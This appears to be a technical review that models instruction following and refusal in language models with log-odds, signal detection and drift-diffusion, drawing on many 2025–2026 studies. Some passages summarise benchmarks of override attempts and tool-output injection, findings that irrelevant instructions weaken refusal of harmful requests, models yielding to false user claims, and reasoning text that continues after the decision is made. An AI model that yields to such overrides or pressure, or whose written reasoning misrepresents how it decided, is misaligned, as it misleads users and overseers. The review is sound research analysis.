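To test additivity, researchers measure the follow rate with neither of two influences, with each alone, and with both. Suppose the rate is 5% with neither and 27% with either one alone, or about −3 and −1 in log-odds. Each influence adds 2 to the log-odds, so if the effects are additive, both together should give +1, a follow rate of 73%. Adding percentage points instead would predict 49%.

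### Examples and steering in one formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, applied this idea to two influences that researchers usually study apart: examples in the prompt and steering. Their tasks give a model a series of answers that fit some persona and measure how likely it is to answer the next question in the same way. They treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, the persona and the model's default behaviour:

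log-odds of persona = log(prior odds) + log(probability of the examples under the persona / probability under the default)

The first term, b, is the model's starting bias and does not depend on the examples. It is negative for a persona that the model would not normally adopt.

The second term grows with the number of examples, N. If every example counted equally, it would grow in proportion to N. But earlier studies found that later examples improve a model's predictions by less and less, following a power law. The nth example then contributes about A·n^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1, and summing from the first example to the Nth gives approximately

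A / (1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

Steering enters through the assumption that models represent concepts as directions. If a linear classifier can read the log-odds of the persona from the activations, adding m times the persona's direction changes the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt. Call this amount k·m (k is now the effect of one unit of steering, not a threshold). The whole model is

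log-odds = k·m + b + γN^(1−α)

For example, if b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds without steering are √N − 4. In the last column, steering adds 1 to the log-odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Without steering | With steering worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 36 | 88% | 95% |

The midpoint, where the persona becomes more likely than the default, is at

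N* = (−(k·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Steering worth +1 moves the midpoint from 16 examples to 9, and another +1 moves it to 4. Steering worth −1 moves it from 16 to 25. Equal steps of steering replace different numbers of examples because each example adds less than the one before. Near the midpoint, a small change in either influence can change the model's usual answer, even though the formula is continuous.

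### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues used five main sets of 1,000 questions, each asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. Each set tested one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism or the belief that life has no meaning. "Yes" fitted the persona on half the questions and "No" on the other half, so a general tendency to agree would not help the model match the persona. The researchers varied the number of examples (from 0 to 128) and the steering strength, and read the probability of each answer from the model's output. They averaged these probabilities over 100 random prompts for each combination, then fitted k, b, γ and α to the averages.

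They tested the formula on steering strengths that weren't used to fit it. In Llama-3.1-8B, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at r = 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the predicted midpoints correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. Both correlations were 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B, and they were 0.98 and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. It was less accurate for traits that models already tend to claim, such as an interest in science (0.87).

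The midpoints are better evidence than the correlation with the full data, because any rule that makes the probability rise from near 0% to near 100% in roughly the right place would correlate strongly with that data, whether or not it added log-odds. The test was also fairly easy, since many of the omitted strengths lay between strengths used for fitting.

The formula describes averages, and Bigelow and colleagues note that it fits them better than it fits the raw data. An average can hide how individual prompts behave. Suppose half the prompts have log-odds of −3 and half have +3, for an average probability of 50%. An influence that adds 2 to every prompt's log-odds raises the two halves to 27% and 99%, and their average to 63%. Judged by the average, the influence appears to add only about 0.5. As before, a smooth average is also compatible with all-or-nothing switching. The probabilities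 of individual prompts could reveal such switching without repeated sampling, because the researchers read those probabilities directly.

The additive range is limited too. Very strong steering pushed the probability towards 50%, even in prompts with many examples of the persona, so Bigelow and colleagues restricted the fit to moderate strengths. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. It had no clear effect on behaviour in phi-4-mini, where the method may have failed to find the right direction or the model may represent the concept differently. The theory covers only choices between two concepts, and it is not obvious how it would extend to conflicting instructions from a developer, a user and a retrieved document.

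As with the blank image, a constant shift from steering could equally well be a change in the evidence or the threshold, so the fit does not show that steering changes a "prior" in any deeper sense.

### Equal answers with unequal evidence behind them

Two prompts can give the same result now but different results after the same number of examples is added to each. In the example above, a model is at 50% after 16 examples without steering, and also after 9 examples with steering worth +1. Seven more examples would raise the first to 69% and the second to 73%, because each additional example has less effect than the one before.

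In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models carry the weight of their evidence forward in this way. They gave nine open-weight models information about a biased coin, either as a written record of tosses or as a summary of the counts, and then added sixteen new tosses. An ideal observer would treat a record of 64 tosses and a summary of the same tosses identically. But when the two forms led to the same estimate, the new tosses moved the summary-based estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record-based one in four of six models. In a fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, they moved the record-based estimate 2.5 times as far, and only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike. Larger models did no better, and across all nine, which ranged up to 397 billion parameters, the models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they saw a record and 9 to 151 when they saw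 a summary.

Li and colleagues also steered three of the models towards a different proportion of heads. Steering at every token added a constant offset in log-odds that new evidence did not remove, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. When they steered only at the end of the record, sixteen new tosses left at most 12% of the steered change in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of a difference that came from real records. A neutral passage of the same length did not erase the steered change. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the steered change lasted about as well as a difference from real records.

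Their explanation is that models keep no running count of evidence and re-estimate it from the text each time, so nothing sustains activations that are added without supporting text. This would also explain why reasoning helps: when models wrote out the counts before answering, the 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If the explanation is right, the model recalculates the sum in the formula from the whole prompt rather than adding each new sentence to a stored total, and the prompt's format affects the result.

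An instruction can act as a constraint rather than as evidence, meaning that it has infinite weight in the sum and no amount of evidence can shift it. Some of Li and colleagues' prompts told the model to assume a given probability of heads, and the strictest version required this regardless of any observations. When asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, no model revised the instructed figure after seeing new tosses. But four models did revise it when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, although the same probability determines both answers. Whether an instruction works as a constraint or as evidence seems to depend on the question as well as the instruction.

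### Social pressure against what the model knows

A user who insists on a wrong answer sets up a direct contest between the prompt and the model's knowledge. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, describe this as a competition between two signals, which they measure from the model's output scores:

I = score of the true answer − score of the false answer, both without pressure

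S = score of the false answer with pressure − its score without pressure

They hypothesized that the model gives in when S exceeds I. They tested this on about 3,000 exam questions, with pressure from either one authoritative user or three agents who agreed with each other. When they plotted S against I, a straight line separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it resisted. The line's accuracy was 90% for InternLM3-8B, 86% for Qwen2.5-7B and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B.

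Zhang and Chen conclude that compliance is the predictable result of competing signals. But much of this result follows from the definitions. Let T be the change that pressure makes to the score of the true answer. The false answer then outscores the true one exactly when

S − T > I

If pressure barely changes the true answer's score, the rule S > I has to work for any model, whether it weighs the two signals by degrees or switches into an agreeable state.

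Comparing compliance with the model's confidence is more informative, because confidence can be measured before any pressure is applied. Zhang and Chen define the confidence margin as the probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. In InternLM3, compliance fell along a clean S-curve, from high rates at negative margins to almost none above 0.6. In Llama-3.1, compliance fell almost in a straight line, and the model still complied with a single user in about 20% of cases at a margin of 0.8. Qwen2.5 complied under aggressive group pressure more than 60% of the time even when its margin was close to 1.

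The scale of the margin may be why the Qwen result appears to break the additive rule, under which full confidence should outweigh any pressure. If only two answers are in play, a margin of 0.99 corresponds to log-odds of 5.3 and a margin of 0.9999 to 9.9. Under pressure worth 6 in log-odds, the model would comply 67% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second, yet the two cases would be almost indistinguishable on a plot of the margin. Plotting compliance against I, which does not flatten out near certainty, would show whether the additive rule holds.

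In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions in prompts that asserted a false answer, such as New York as the capital of France. They measured how strongly each answer was present inside the model as it reasoned by inserting activations from the reasoning into a separate run of the same model and checking whether the resulting text named the true or the false answer. The table gives the median difference for Gemma-3-27B, where positive values favour the true answer.

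| Prompt | True answer minus false answer |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 |
| False claim attributed to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 |
| False claim without a source | −0.35 |
| False claim attributed to an encyclopedia | −0.40 |
| False claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 |

Both the reliability of a source and an explicit instruction shift the balance between the answers by degrees. The balance tended to be positive when the model gave the true answer and negative when it gave the false one. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues strengthened the losing answer's representation during the reasoning, the gap between the two output scores moved in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, compared with 50% expected by chance.

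These results support a graded competition but don't yet show that the effects of sources and instructions add. Testing that would require combining a source with an instruction, such as an encyclopedia's claim with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge, and comparing the combined effect with the sum of the two separate effects.

### When stronger wording does not help

If instructions add up, strengthening one should never make the model follow it less. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested this with 32 model configurations. In one part of the benchmark, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system prompt. The models passed an average of 78.3% of tests when the system prompt only stated the rule, and 93.2% when it added reinforcing clauses and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. With a third, still stricter version, the average fell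 to 85.0%.

To pass a test in the strictest version, a model had to both keep the rule and give the exact refusal prescribed. The fall from 93.2% to 85% therefore does not show that models broke the rule more often. If they had still kept it 93.2% of the time, leaving out the prescribed refusal in 9% of those cases would be enough to produce the lower score. Individual models also changed in opposite directions, with DeepSeek V3.1 falling from 88.6% to 41.1% and Qwen 3 235B rising from 70.6% to 82.0%.

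Comparing the stated rule with the reinforced one is a cleaner test because the criterion for passing stayed the same. Converting the scores to log-odds shows roughly how much the reinforcement affected each model.

| Model | Rule stated | Rule reinforced | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 37.5 | 1.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 60.9% | 85.4% | 24.5 | 1.3 |
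| MiniMax M2.5 | 64.5% | 86.6% | 22.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| GLM 5 | 80.1% | 99.1% | 19.0 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 96.4% | 96.1% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The gains in Qwen, Nova, MiniMax and DeepSeek differ by a factor of two in percentage points but are nearly equal in log-odds, as expected if the added clauses had a similar fixed value in each model. The other three models don't fit this pattern. GLM's figure is imprecise because small errors near 100% change the log-odds a lot, but Grok seems to have gained nothing. All these figures are also averages over different rules, which distorts the log-odds, as in the earlier example of averaged prompts.

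In another part of the benchmark, the conflicting instruction appears in text returned by a tool, and the system prompt warns the model about such text in increasingly strong terms. The average did rise with each stronger warning, from 63.4% to 69.3% and then 76.2%. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same rate, 31.0% and 31.6%, but finished at 88.9% and 35.2%. The same warnings raised the log-odds by 2.9 for Grok and 0.2 for Nova. An additive model can fit these results by giving each piece of text a different value for each language model, but it can't predict those values.

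### Many instructions at once

Prompts with many instructions that the model should follow together are a harder case for additivity. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) combined 538 queries with up to ten instructions each, leaving out combinations known to be contradictory. The share of instructions that Llama-3.3-70B followed still fell from 88% with two instructions to 66% with ten.

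They attribute part of this to soft conflicts, pairs of instructions that are hard but possible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure these conflicts, they gave the model each pair on its own and counted the replies that broke one or both instructions. They then added the counts for all pairs in a prompt and divided the total by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten.

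The total score grows with the number of instructions because each one has more partners to conflict with, not because individual pairs become harder. With n instructions, each has n − 1 partners, and dividing the scores by n − 1 gives between 0.22 and 0.24 at every size. The score also counts failures unrelated to conflict, since an instruction that is hard by itself will often fail in a pair.

This suggests a simple extension of the additive rule. If every additional instruction lowers the log-odds of following each of the others by a fixed amount g, then

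log-odds of following one instruction = h − g(n − 1)

where h is the value for that instruction alone. For Llama-3.3-70B, the fall from 88% to 66% works out at a g of about 0.17.

The same formula can produce declines that look quite different. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. Some models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined faster. Others, such as GPT-4.1, declined in roughly a straight line, and models such as Llama 4 Scout fell steeply at once and then levelled off. With 500 words specified, the best model included 68% of them. That figure dates from mid-2025 and is a poor guide to current models, but the three shapes are still relevant, and they need not come from three different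 mechanisms. The hypothetical figures below all come from the one formula, with different values of h and g.

| h | g | 10 instructions | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.012 | 99.7% | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.006 | 81% | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 58% | 19% | 1% | 0% |

The first row stays high and then drops, the second is close to a straight line, and the third falls early. The three rows are different stretches of the same S-curve. The formula does not explain why the weakest models levelled off at 7% to 15% instead of falling to zero, but some of the required words would probably appear in a business report anyway.

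*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found a similar regularity with up to ten instructions. A logistic curve based only on the number of instructions predicted performance with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99. GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time. When given ten, it followed each one 85% of the time, but followed all ten in only 21% of replies. If the ten failed independently, the figure would be 0.85^10, or 20%. Most of the drop from 94% to 21% therefore comes from multiplying ten fairly high probabilities, not from a sudden loss of ability. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which tested 10 to 160 instructions, describes the decline with more instructions as a repeatedly confirmed finding.

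However, a single value of g is too simple, because the effect of an extra instruction depends on which instructions are already there. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters in 97% of cases when that was the only style rule, but in 2% when there were five others. This is a loss of about 1.5 in log-odds per added rule, nine times the average for Llama-3.3-70B. Elder and colleagues note that three instructions can conflict even when no two of them do, as with limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence. They suggest that such conflicts are one reason their conflict score predicted failures less well in longer lists, where the correlation weakened from −0.79 for two instructions to −0.37 for ten. They also suggest that having more instructions may in itself make them harder to follow.

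Those tests cannot isolate such a burden, because the instructions all constrain the same text. Kutomanov (2026) makes this objection in *Instruction Capacity* and avoids the problem by using rules that each replace one particular word with another in a meaningless text, so following one rule never makes another harder to follow. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, got 95% right with up to 37 or 38 rules, or up to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. Its accuracy fell further as more rules were added.

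*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* similarly reports that adding neutral instructions can make models refuse harmful requests less often. Under plain addition, an instruction irrelevant to a decision should contribute nothing to it. The log-odds of following one instruction must therefore include a negative term for the rest of the prompt, even when the rest does not conflict with that instruction.

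## Drift-diffusion models and the build-up of a decision over time

Signal detection theory and the additive rule both treat a decision as a single comparison with a threshold. But many language models now write hundreds of words of reasoning before they answer, and the evidence can change while they write. For decisions that take time, psychologists use the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978 to explain both which of two responses people choose and how long they take.

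### How the model works

In a drift-diffusion model, the evidence x starts between two boundaries, +B and −B, and wanders until it reaches one of them. For a request that a language model might refuse, the upper boundary could stand for refusing and the lower one for answering. During a short interval dt, the evidence changes by

dx = μ dt + s dW

where μ is the drift (the average rate at which evidence builds up), s is the amount of noise, and dW is a random disturbance with mean 0 and variance dt. Researchers usually set s to 1, as *Semantic influences on object detection* explains, and read μ as a signal-to-noise ratio. This loses nothing, because doubling μ, s and B together leaves every choice and every time unchanged.

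If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, at 0, then

P(upper) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB/s²))

mean time = (B/μ) · tanh(μB/s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The second formula follows from the first. The evidence finishes at +B with probability P and at −B otherwise, so its average finishing point is B(2P − 1), which equals B · tanh(μB/s²). Since it moves μ units per unit of time on average, dividing by μ gives the mean time. With no drift, each boundary is equally likely and the mean time is B²/s².

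The formula for P is the S-shaped curve of the graded account again, with drift in place of the evidence above the threshold and a steepness of 2B/s². A decider can also start with a bias, at some point x₀ closer to one boundary. The chance of reaching the upper boundary is then

P(upper) = (1 − e^(−2μ(B + x₀)/s²)) / (1 − e^(−4μB/s²))

The table compares four hypothetical deciders with s = 1. Harmful requests have a drift of μ towards refusing, and harmless ones have an equal drift towards answering.

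| Decider | μ | B | Start | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Mean time, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 27% | 0.92 |
| Strong evidence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Weak evidence, more caution | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 3.05 |
| Weak evidence, biased towards refusing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 88% | 50% | 0.66 |

The last three deciders refuse harmful requests equally often, but for different reasons. Signal detection theory distinguishes the biased decider, whose criterion is −0.59, from the others, whose criterion is 0. But it gives the decider with strong evidence and the cautious decider the same d' of 2.36, compared with 1.23 for the first decider. Only the decision times show that the cautious decider has weak evidence and compensates by taking four times as long. The extra time improves accuracy because noise averages out, as *A reinforcement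 learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* explains. *Cognitive Control of Working Memory* calls the drift rate analogous to d', but the analogy holds only while the boundaries stay fixed.

When the evidence starts midway between the two boundaries, this basic model predicts that wrong responses take as long as right ones on average, but people's errors are often slower. According to *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, letting the drift vary from trial to trial accounts for this, because the trials with the weakest drift are both the slowest and the most likely to end in error. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) use a version with six parameters as a benchmark. These are the drift, the boundary, the starting bias, the time taken by everything other than deciding (such as reading the question and pressing a key), the variability of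 the drift, and the variability of that extra time.

### What could count as time

A language model has no single equivalent of a person's response time. How long it takes to respond depends on the hardware and on how busy the servers are. Three other measures are better candidates.

| Unit of time | Drift | Noise | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Average push towards refusing per layer | Differences between prompts | None before the last layer |
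| Reasoning tokens | Average change in the log-odds of refusing per token | Random choice of tokens | Wherever the reasoning ends |
| Conversation turns | Average change per exchange | Variation in what the user writes, and random choice of tokens | First reply that breaks the instruction |

### Layers

Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) accordingly writes the final activation as a running sum:

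final activation = activation at an earlier layer + contributions of all later layers

A request's position along the refusal direction is therefore also a running sum, which each layer raises or lowers. A diffusion model also requires random noise and a boundary that can end the process early, and both are missing here. Llama-3.1-8B sends every token through all 32 layers however clear the case is, so no boundary can stop it early. A forward pass, which is a single run through the layers, contains no random noise.

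What remains is a decision with a fixed deadline. Suppose the pushes vary independently between layers and between prompts. After L layers, the evidence has a mean of μL for harmful requests and −μL for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of s√L. The sensitivity is then

d' = 2μ√L / s

The drift-diffusion model reduces to signal detection theory here because every decision takes the same time, so time gives no information about the decision. Adding layers does not necessarily improve discrimination either. If a prompt that gets an unusually strong push in one layer gets one in every layer, the spread grows as fast as the mean and d' stays constant.

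The path through the layers may still show how the decision forms. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) treats an item as requiring little effort if the model is already confident of the right answer in early layers. Researchers look for such early answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the activations of an earlier layer. The predictions usually start diffuse and narrow gradually, but Barez and colleagues describe tasks on which they stay flat until the last few layers. They also caution that the method depends on a middle layer's activations already being in the format that the final step uses. A flat prediction may therefore mean only that the formats differ.

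Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, used the logit lens on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters as they answered multiple-choice questions. For each model, they identified the layer where its final answer rose most in rank among the four options. In Qwen3-4B, this was always layer 25, and the change was abrupt. On questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy was 26% before this layer, about chance, then 87% after it and 86% at the end. The change in Llama-3.1-8B was less complete. On one set of science questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 59% at layer 18, then reached 74% by the last layer.

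Qwen's decision layer was the same for everyday knowledge and graduate-level science, although a diffusion account would predict that easy questions settle in earlier layers than hard ones. Changing the number of options did not move the layer either. This suggests a fixed stage of processing, perhaps the one that turns a choice into a letter. The layer stood out more clearly when the options had letters or ordinary numerals than when they had Roman numerals, which fits this explanation. The model may have favoured one option earlier, in a form that the logit lens cannot read.

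Refusal appears to develop more gradually across layers than the answer to a multiple-choice question. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the right letter jumped within about four layers. On open questions about hazardous subjects, the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11, and it rose further on questions the model usually refused.

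The gradual curve is an average, so it could hide jumps at different layers. Epifantsev and colleagues also used a tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer's activations. A rising curve therefore shows that the refusal is becoming more predictable, which does not necessarily mean that each layer adds evidence for it.

Evidence can also appear late because of the calculation it requires. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained small two-layer networks to judge which of two distributions a data point came from. When the distributions differed in their means, the ideal measure of evidence was partly readable early in the network. When they differed in their spread, it became readable only at the final layer. The network still came closer to ideal accuracy on the spread task (83% against an ideal 84%) than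 on the means task (78% against 85%).

### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer. The length of this text varies from run to run, and the random choice of each token acts as noise, so it has the two ingredients of a drift-diffusion model that the layers lack. The layers at a single token can't substitute for this process. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that at the first token of the reasoning, the later layers suppress refusal words whether or not the model goes on to refuse.

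In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning affects its decision to refuse or comply. They gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning per request, and sampled five answers from each piece. Fixing the reasoning removed much of the variation in answers in all four models, and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B. If the models had decided before reasoning, answers based on the same reasoning would have varied as much as answers based on different reasoning.

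To find where the decision forms, they took 32 requests for which the outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the outcome was mostly fixed within the first few sentences, and often after one. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. For one such pair, the continuations averaged 0.98 and 0.00 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually, both in individual reasoning traces and on average.

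A diffusion process would produce results like those from GPT-OSS-20B, but so would many other processes. If a model refuses in 60% of continuations after three sentences, its refusal rate averaged over all the fourth sentences it might write must also be 60%, by the rules of probability. The rate therefore has no average trend before it ends near 0% or 100%, whatever the mechanism. The mechanisms differ in the size of the steps by which the rate changes. Diffusion would change it in many small steps, whereas the Llama model's rate seems to have changed in one large step at the start. Ten continuations are too few to measure small steps, because a rate of 50% estimated from ten continuations has a standard error of 16 percentage points.

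In a diffusion model, the evidence causes the response and is not affected by it, but a language model reads its own reasoning as it writes. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found in one model that written reasoning carries a refusal signal in addition to the one in the activations. An early sentence that leans towards refusing can therefore make later ones lean further towards it. Diffusion models can allow for this by making the drift depend on x, but the simple formulas above then no longer apply.

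The boundary is harder to locate in a language model. A diffusion process stops when the evidence first reaches a boundary, whereas a model stops reasoning when it writes a token that marks the end. A model can therefore keep reasoning after the evidence has reached a boundary, or stop before it does. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned models a probe's refusal reading holds steady for most of the reasoning and then drops sharply at the end, while well-aligned models show little or no drop. If the earlier reading had reached a boundary, the decision should have been final before the drop.

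Models also keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens on nine models to estimate when each had committed to the right answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the text. The two agreed on only 61.9% of reasoning steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps where the internal answer no longer changed but the text still read like deliberation. Replacing the text of these steps had almost no effect on accuracy. The length of the reasoning therefore includes time after the decision as well as before it, and subtracting a constant will not correct for this if the time after the decision varies between questions.

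Researchers can impose a deadline by cutting the reasoning off. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B. On questions that pitted the model's self-interest against its intended values, the share of answers that matched those values rose from 84% with no reasoning to 97% with up to 4,096 tokens. The study also retrained the model on data that was three-quarters harmful. This shifted its answers by 21 percentage points when it answered at once, but by only 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, and longer reasoning made little further difference. A process that usually reaches a boundary early would produce this pattern, but so would any process in which the first few sentences largely determine the answer.

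### Reasoning length and human response times

If reasoning tokens are a kind of time, models should write more when the evidence is weak. The best-known support comes from de Varda and colleagues (2025), who found, according to MIT News, that the problems on which reasoning models do the most processing also take people the longest. Their seven tasks were mostly puzzles with a right answer, such as arithmetic and logic.

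Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, comes closer to the question of following instructions because the task was to apply a written policy. Participants saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to break a rule against hate speech. The 1,854 participants made about 27,000 decisions, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, so this obvious cue didn't help, people took 31% longer, and the models wrote between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) more reasoning.

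The drift-diffusion formulas turn these percentages into predictions about choices. Suppose that the drift is zero when the slurs match and has one fixed size when they don't. The time at zero drift, relative to the time at drift μ, is

(μB/s²) / tanh(μB/s²)

For people this ratio is 1.31, so μB/s² is about 1, and they are predicted to choose the more offensive post in about 88% of the unmatched pairs. The same calculation gives 93% for Gemini and over 99.9% for Qwen. These figures are rough because real pairs differ in how clear they are and people's times include reading. Comparing them with the actual choices would still help show whether the length of a model's reasoning behaves like decision time.

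The time a person took on a pair correlated only weakly with the length of a model's reasoning on the same pair (0.15 to 0.19). When Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93, as one would expect if both measures are noisy. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found that averaging over repeated runs of a model also raises the correlation. People and models chose the better of two explanations for 160 short stories. With one run per story, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B was 0.41 after correcting for the length of the text, and with 25 runs at a higher temperature it was 0.55.

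Such correlations show that the same items are hard for people and models, but they don't show that both accumulate evidence to a boundary. The relation between time and accuracy on a single item is more informative about that. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and found that, on the same visual puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted longer than their failed ones, whereas models wrote more when they failed.

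The models' pattern resembles the slow errors that variable drift explains. People failed quickly, some after only a few edits to the puzzle grid, perhaps because they gave up. Giving up requires a different stopping rule. However, each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the difference between long failures and short successes is a difference between models, not between runs of the same model, and it might arise because weaker models write more.

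Response times in seconds show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, which tested models on oral surgery exam questions, the reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 seconds when it was right. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning, took 0.2 seconds whether it was right or wrong.

There is also evidence against treating extra reasoning as extra caution. Moving the boundaries apart should raise accuracy, as it does in the table of hypothetical deciders, unless accuracy is already near its ceiling. Wang reports that accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks when Vankov and colleagues (2026) increased models' reasoning effort.

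### Does reasoning accumulate evidence or recount it?

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) tested the accumulation of evidence more directly, with a task for which the ideal procedure is known. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a series of letters, one per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The ideal decider keeps a running total:

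new total = old total + 1 for one target letter, − 1 for the other, 0 for anything else

The standard condition had 40 letters, and the two counts differed by 10% of the total, for example 22 against 18. At the last letter, each model either answered at once or reasoned first.

To measure how much each letter counted, Xue and colleagues fitted the equation

final score gap between the two answers = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

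where x is +1 or −1 depending on which target letter appeared at that position, and w is the weight of the position. An ideal count gives every position the same weight.

When the models answered immediately, they gave the correct letter about the same probability as chance. The last few letters had most of the influence on the answer, the first letters had a little, and the middle letters had almost none. This partly resembles a leaky accumulator, a variant of the diffusion model in which some of the evidence is lost at each step. If 10% is lost per letter, a letter shown ten turns before the latest one has 35% of its weight. But a leak would not explain the small extra weight of the first letters.

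With reasoning, the weights became nearly equal and the models did much better. But when they answered, their attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens) to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went back through the letters, wrote down counts and used those counts to answer. The coin-toss experiments described earlier also suggested that models re-estimate from the text instead of keeping a running total.

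The amount of reasoning supports this interpretation. A diffusion process takes less time when the evidence is clearer, and the number of items matters only if the process runs out of them. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, the amount of reasoning grew markedly with the number of letters but shrank only weakly as the difference between the counts increased. The models seem to have recounted the whole series however large the difference was.

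The experiment does not rule out that models accumulate evidence internally. Xue and colleagues did not look for a running total in the activations, and they cite earlier work that found one in a commercial model, which counted characters to predict line breaks. They also studied fairly small models, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token, and did not test people on the same task. Reasoning about refusal might also work quite differently from counting, because a model can write out a definite procedure for counting but not for weighing whether to refuse a borderline request.

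### Conversation turns

Over a long conversation, evidence against an instruction could build up with each exchange. A shop's model told to reply in JSON might do so for nine messages and lapse on the tenth, after the customer has become steadily chattier. The drift would be the average effect of each exchange, and the boundary would be the amount of accumulated evidence at which the model first breaks the instruction.

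This analogy is the loosest of the three. Every turn ends in a reply, so a conversation contains many decisions instead of one, and a model can return to JSON after a lapse. The unequal weights in the letter task also suggest that a model answering directly gives recent turns far more weight than a running sum would.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a refusal earlier in the conversation made some models more likely to comply with a later, unrelated request and others less likely. In a drift-diffusion model, this could be a change in the starting point or in the drift, and we can't tell which from compliance rates alone.

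An informal study posted on an online forum offers some evidence that a model can stop following instructions abruptly during a conversation. It gave Llama-3.1-70B standing instructions, such as never to use contractions, in 26 dialogues of up to 50 turns. The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and the author classed 20 of these changes as sharp transitions, most often around turn 10, rather than gradual drift.

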